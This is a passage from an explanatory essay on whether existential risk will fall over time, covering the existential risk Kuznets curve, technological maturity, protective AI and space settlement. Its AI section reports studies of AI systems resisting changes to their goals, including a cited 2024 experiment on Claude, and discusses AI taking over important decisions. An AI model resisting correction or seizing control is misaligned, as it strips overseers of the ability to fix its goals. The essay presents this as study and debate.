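While society is poor, extra consumption is worth so much that the government gives up none of it for safety, and the hazard rate rises with technology. Once society is richer, the government starts to give up some consumption for safety, and the hazard rate falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall the "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the curves economists have drawn for inequality and pollution.

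The economists start their example in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard rate is 0.1% a year today, climbs to about 0.17% over the next 25 years, and then declines. In the long run it falls by 0.4% a year, so it takes over 170 years to halve. That is still fast enough to give the 65% chance of survival mentioned earlier. They took γ and the growth rate from other research, but neither the date of the peak nor the 65% is a forecast.

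Within about 60 years of the peak, the example also requires society to give up half of everything it could consume, though people still get richer by about 0.8% a year. By comparison, Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, or roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the effort, because it leaves out the many measures that also guard against smaller disasters, as well as the income people lose through safety regulation.

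Most estimates of γ are above 1, which supports the argument, but they come from ordinary decisions about saving, work and financial risk. The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner warn in *The Economics of p(doom)* that such decisions may reveal little about how much existential risk humanity would accept.

### When governments don't follow the best policy

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, faster growth makes people safer partly because it brings strict regulation sooner, so they say their result is not a case against regulation. If governments respond badly enough for long enough, growth could raise the total risk instead. They cite a 2024 paper by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that actual policy is far from optimal, even by the usual standards of cost-benefit analysis.

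A simple calculation shows why this is plausible. American agencies commonly value preventing one death at $10 million or more. At $10 million, lowering the chance that everyone in the United States dies by just 0.01 percentage points is worth

340 million × 0.0001 × $10 million = $340 billion

This counts only Americans alive today, so governments don't need to care about the distant future to justify spending much more on safety, provided they can find measures that work.

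Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils, but he has three objections to the version that Aschenbrenner published in 2020. First, danger in that version comes from consumption, which makes sense for climate change but not for engineered pathogens or rogue AI, where the danger comes from technology. Second, he notes that safety research can itself create dangers. A device for pushing asteroids away from Earth could also push them toward it, and people might be more likely to use it that way. Third, he doubts that countries will spend enough on safety, because each would prefer that others pay.

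Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that his criticism does not apply to their newer model. The objection about consumption no longer applies, because A now raises the hazard rate directly. The asteroid example still applies unless β is greater than α, as they assume. They accept that governments may not follow the best policy, so the third objection still applies.

Rivalry makes that objection stronger. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early draft, points out that countries can build dangerous weapons out of fear of being conquered, however rich they are. In the model, a rich society gives up consumption because it has plenty, but a government that fears invasion may think it needs a weapon to survive.

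The people who decide may also care less about safety than everyone else. Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk of immediate extinction a government should accept in exchange for AI that raises economic growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. With a discount rate of 3%, the acceptable risk is about 0.28% if γ is 1.5 and 45% if γ is 1. They suggest that the decision may be made by a few company heads and politicians, who seem unusually willing to take risks. So even if most people have a γ above 1, humanity may behave as if its γ were lower.

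Another hope is that people will become wiser. Ord compares humanity to a young person who may grow more patient, prudent and united. Thorstad asks how much this could achieve. A country with a twentieth of the world's population has at least a twentieth of the world's interest in preventing extinction, so uniting with everyone else would make the problem at most 20 times as important to its government. But cutting the risk from 20% per century to 0.01% would be a 2,000-fold reduction.

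Unity would make governments care about everyone, and it would also end their need to arm against one another. The second effect could remove some dangers entirely, and Thorstad's calculation leaves it out. He is right, though, that nobody has explained how humanity would become so united or patient within a few centuries.

### When there is nothing left to discover

The danger might also fall because dangerous discoveries run out. Bostrom calls a civilization technologically mature when its productivity and its control over nature are close to the highest level possible. In his comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn, people would by then have drawn almost every ball. If 500 risky inventions remained and each had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe when people first built it, the chance of getting through all of them would be

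0.999^500 ≈ 0.61

After technological maturity, there would be almost no transition risk. An aligned superintelligence could bring maturity sooner, and could improve the odds of reaching it safely if it helped people test each invention more thoroughly.

State risk would remain, because a mature civilization would still know how to make a deadly pathogen. But it would know every feasible defense and have plenty of time to install them all, so new threats would no longer surprise its defenders. They could still fail through neglect or war. If one of Nielsen's dominant recipes for ruin exists, a mature civilization would probably have found it and couldn't hope for a better defense later. It would have to prevent anyone from using the recipe for as long as civilization lasts.

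Maturity also conflicts with the argument from wealth, which requires technology to keep advancing forever. Suppose that technology in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example grows by 2% a year for 1,000 years after the peak and then stops. It would have grown by a factor of nearly 500 million, and the hazard rate would stay at about 0.003% a year. Civilization would eventually end, after a little over 30,000 more years on average. Growth that continues can also be too slow. If technology eventually grows in proportion to t^k instead of exponentially, civilization in the example can survive forever only if k is greater than 5.

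This result assumes that no level of technology is perfectly safe. If a mature civilization could make every remaining kind of catastrophe physically impossible, the hazard rate could reach zero without further growth. No one has shown whether this is possible.

### A guardian that lasts

An AI that protects people might keep reducing the danger after they had stopped getting richer. Thorstad mentions in a footnote that AI could end the time of perils, for example by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. He doesn't pursue the idea because it raises too many difficult questions for one paper. His objections to arguments from wisdom, wealth and space therefore don't address the optimist's main hope, which is that AI will provide the protection.

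In Growiec and Prettner's best case, AI takes over the important decisions and is both aligned and corrigible. By corrigible they mean that the AI corrects its goals when new information shows they were flawed, but otherwise keeps them stable as it improves itself. Humanity survives forever in this case because they assume a hazard rate of zero and leave out dangers from other sources.

An AI that is aligned at first can still cause a catastrophe later. For example, it might run an economy that releases a pollutant nobody knows to be harmful. If people could no longer correct the AI's goals when they learned of the harm, the danger would grow along with the economy, as in the version of Growiec and Prettner's model where nothing reduces existential risk. Growiec and Prettner expect an AI's goals to become fixed by default, because an AI pursuing one goal has a reason to resist being given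 another. They cite a 2024 experiment that found such resistance in Anthropic's Claude.

They write the chance of an AI catastrophe as

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

where p₁ is the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, p₂ that it takes over, p₃ that it is misaligned from the start, and p₄ that it is aligned at first but not corrigible. If all four are 50%, the total is about 19%, and a third of this comes from AI that was aligned when it took over. The 50% figures are only an illustration, but they show that success at the start may leave much of the danger in place.

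Making the AI's goals easy to change would create the opposite problem, because a mistake or an attacker could then change them for the worse. As with the chain of AI generations, the chances of such a failure would have to shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. The AI could also stop working. If it had run everything for centuries, people might not know how to operate the machines that kept them alive.

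These dangers are smaller if people need the AI only for a limited time. It could help them build defenses that work without it, such as clean indoor air and software proven secure, and then give up most of its power. Any danger that requires constant watching would remain, and people would have to be sure that the AI would step down.

### Spreading into space

Sagan thought that every surviving civilization must eventually settle other worlds, because a single catastrophe can destroy a civilization that has only one. The astronomer Milan Ćirković has defended this view at length. If the settlements are independent, their protection multiplies. Suppose that each has a 10% chance of dying out in a given century, that survivors resettle any that are lost, and that humanity adds one settlement every century. The chance that all of them die out is 10% in the first century, 1% in the second and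 0.1% in the third. The chance that humanity survives forever is

0.9 × 0.99 × 0.999 × … ≈ 0.89

Space settlement is therefore one of the few proposals that give a clear reason to expect the hazard rate to keep falling. But the calculation fails if one event can destroy every settlement at once. If the chance of such an event is even 0.1% per century, the chance of survival falls to about 37% after 100,000 years and keeps falling toward zero.

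Thorstad argues that space settlements would do little against the worst dangers in the next few centuries. They would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes at 1 in 10,000 this century, compared with 1 in 6 for existential risk as a whole. A superintelligence that had taken over Earth could probably reach Mars too, and so could a pathogen that spread before anyone fell ill. A Martian colony would also need to survive without supplies from Earth. Settling other stars would offer more protection, because a threat could not travel faster than light and distant settlements might have years to prepare. Thorstad expects interstellar settlement to take many millennia.

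Some writers, including the political scientist Daniel Deudney, argue that settling space would make humanity less safe, partly because it could lead to military conflict. Each settlement is also another place where someone could develop a dangerous technology. A world authority that could police every laboratory on Earth would not have that control over distant settlements. If people ten light-years away started building a weapon that could destroy other worlds, Earth would not learn of it for ten years, and inspectors would need at least another ten to get there.

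So distance protects people from dangers that cannot travel, but makes the others harder to stop. Settlers could take a copy of the protecting AI to watch for dangerous research. The copies would have to stay aligned for thousands of years, and any warning that one had failed would take years to reach the others.
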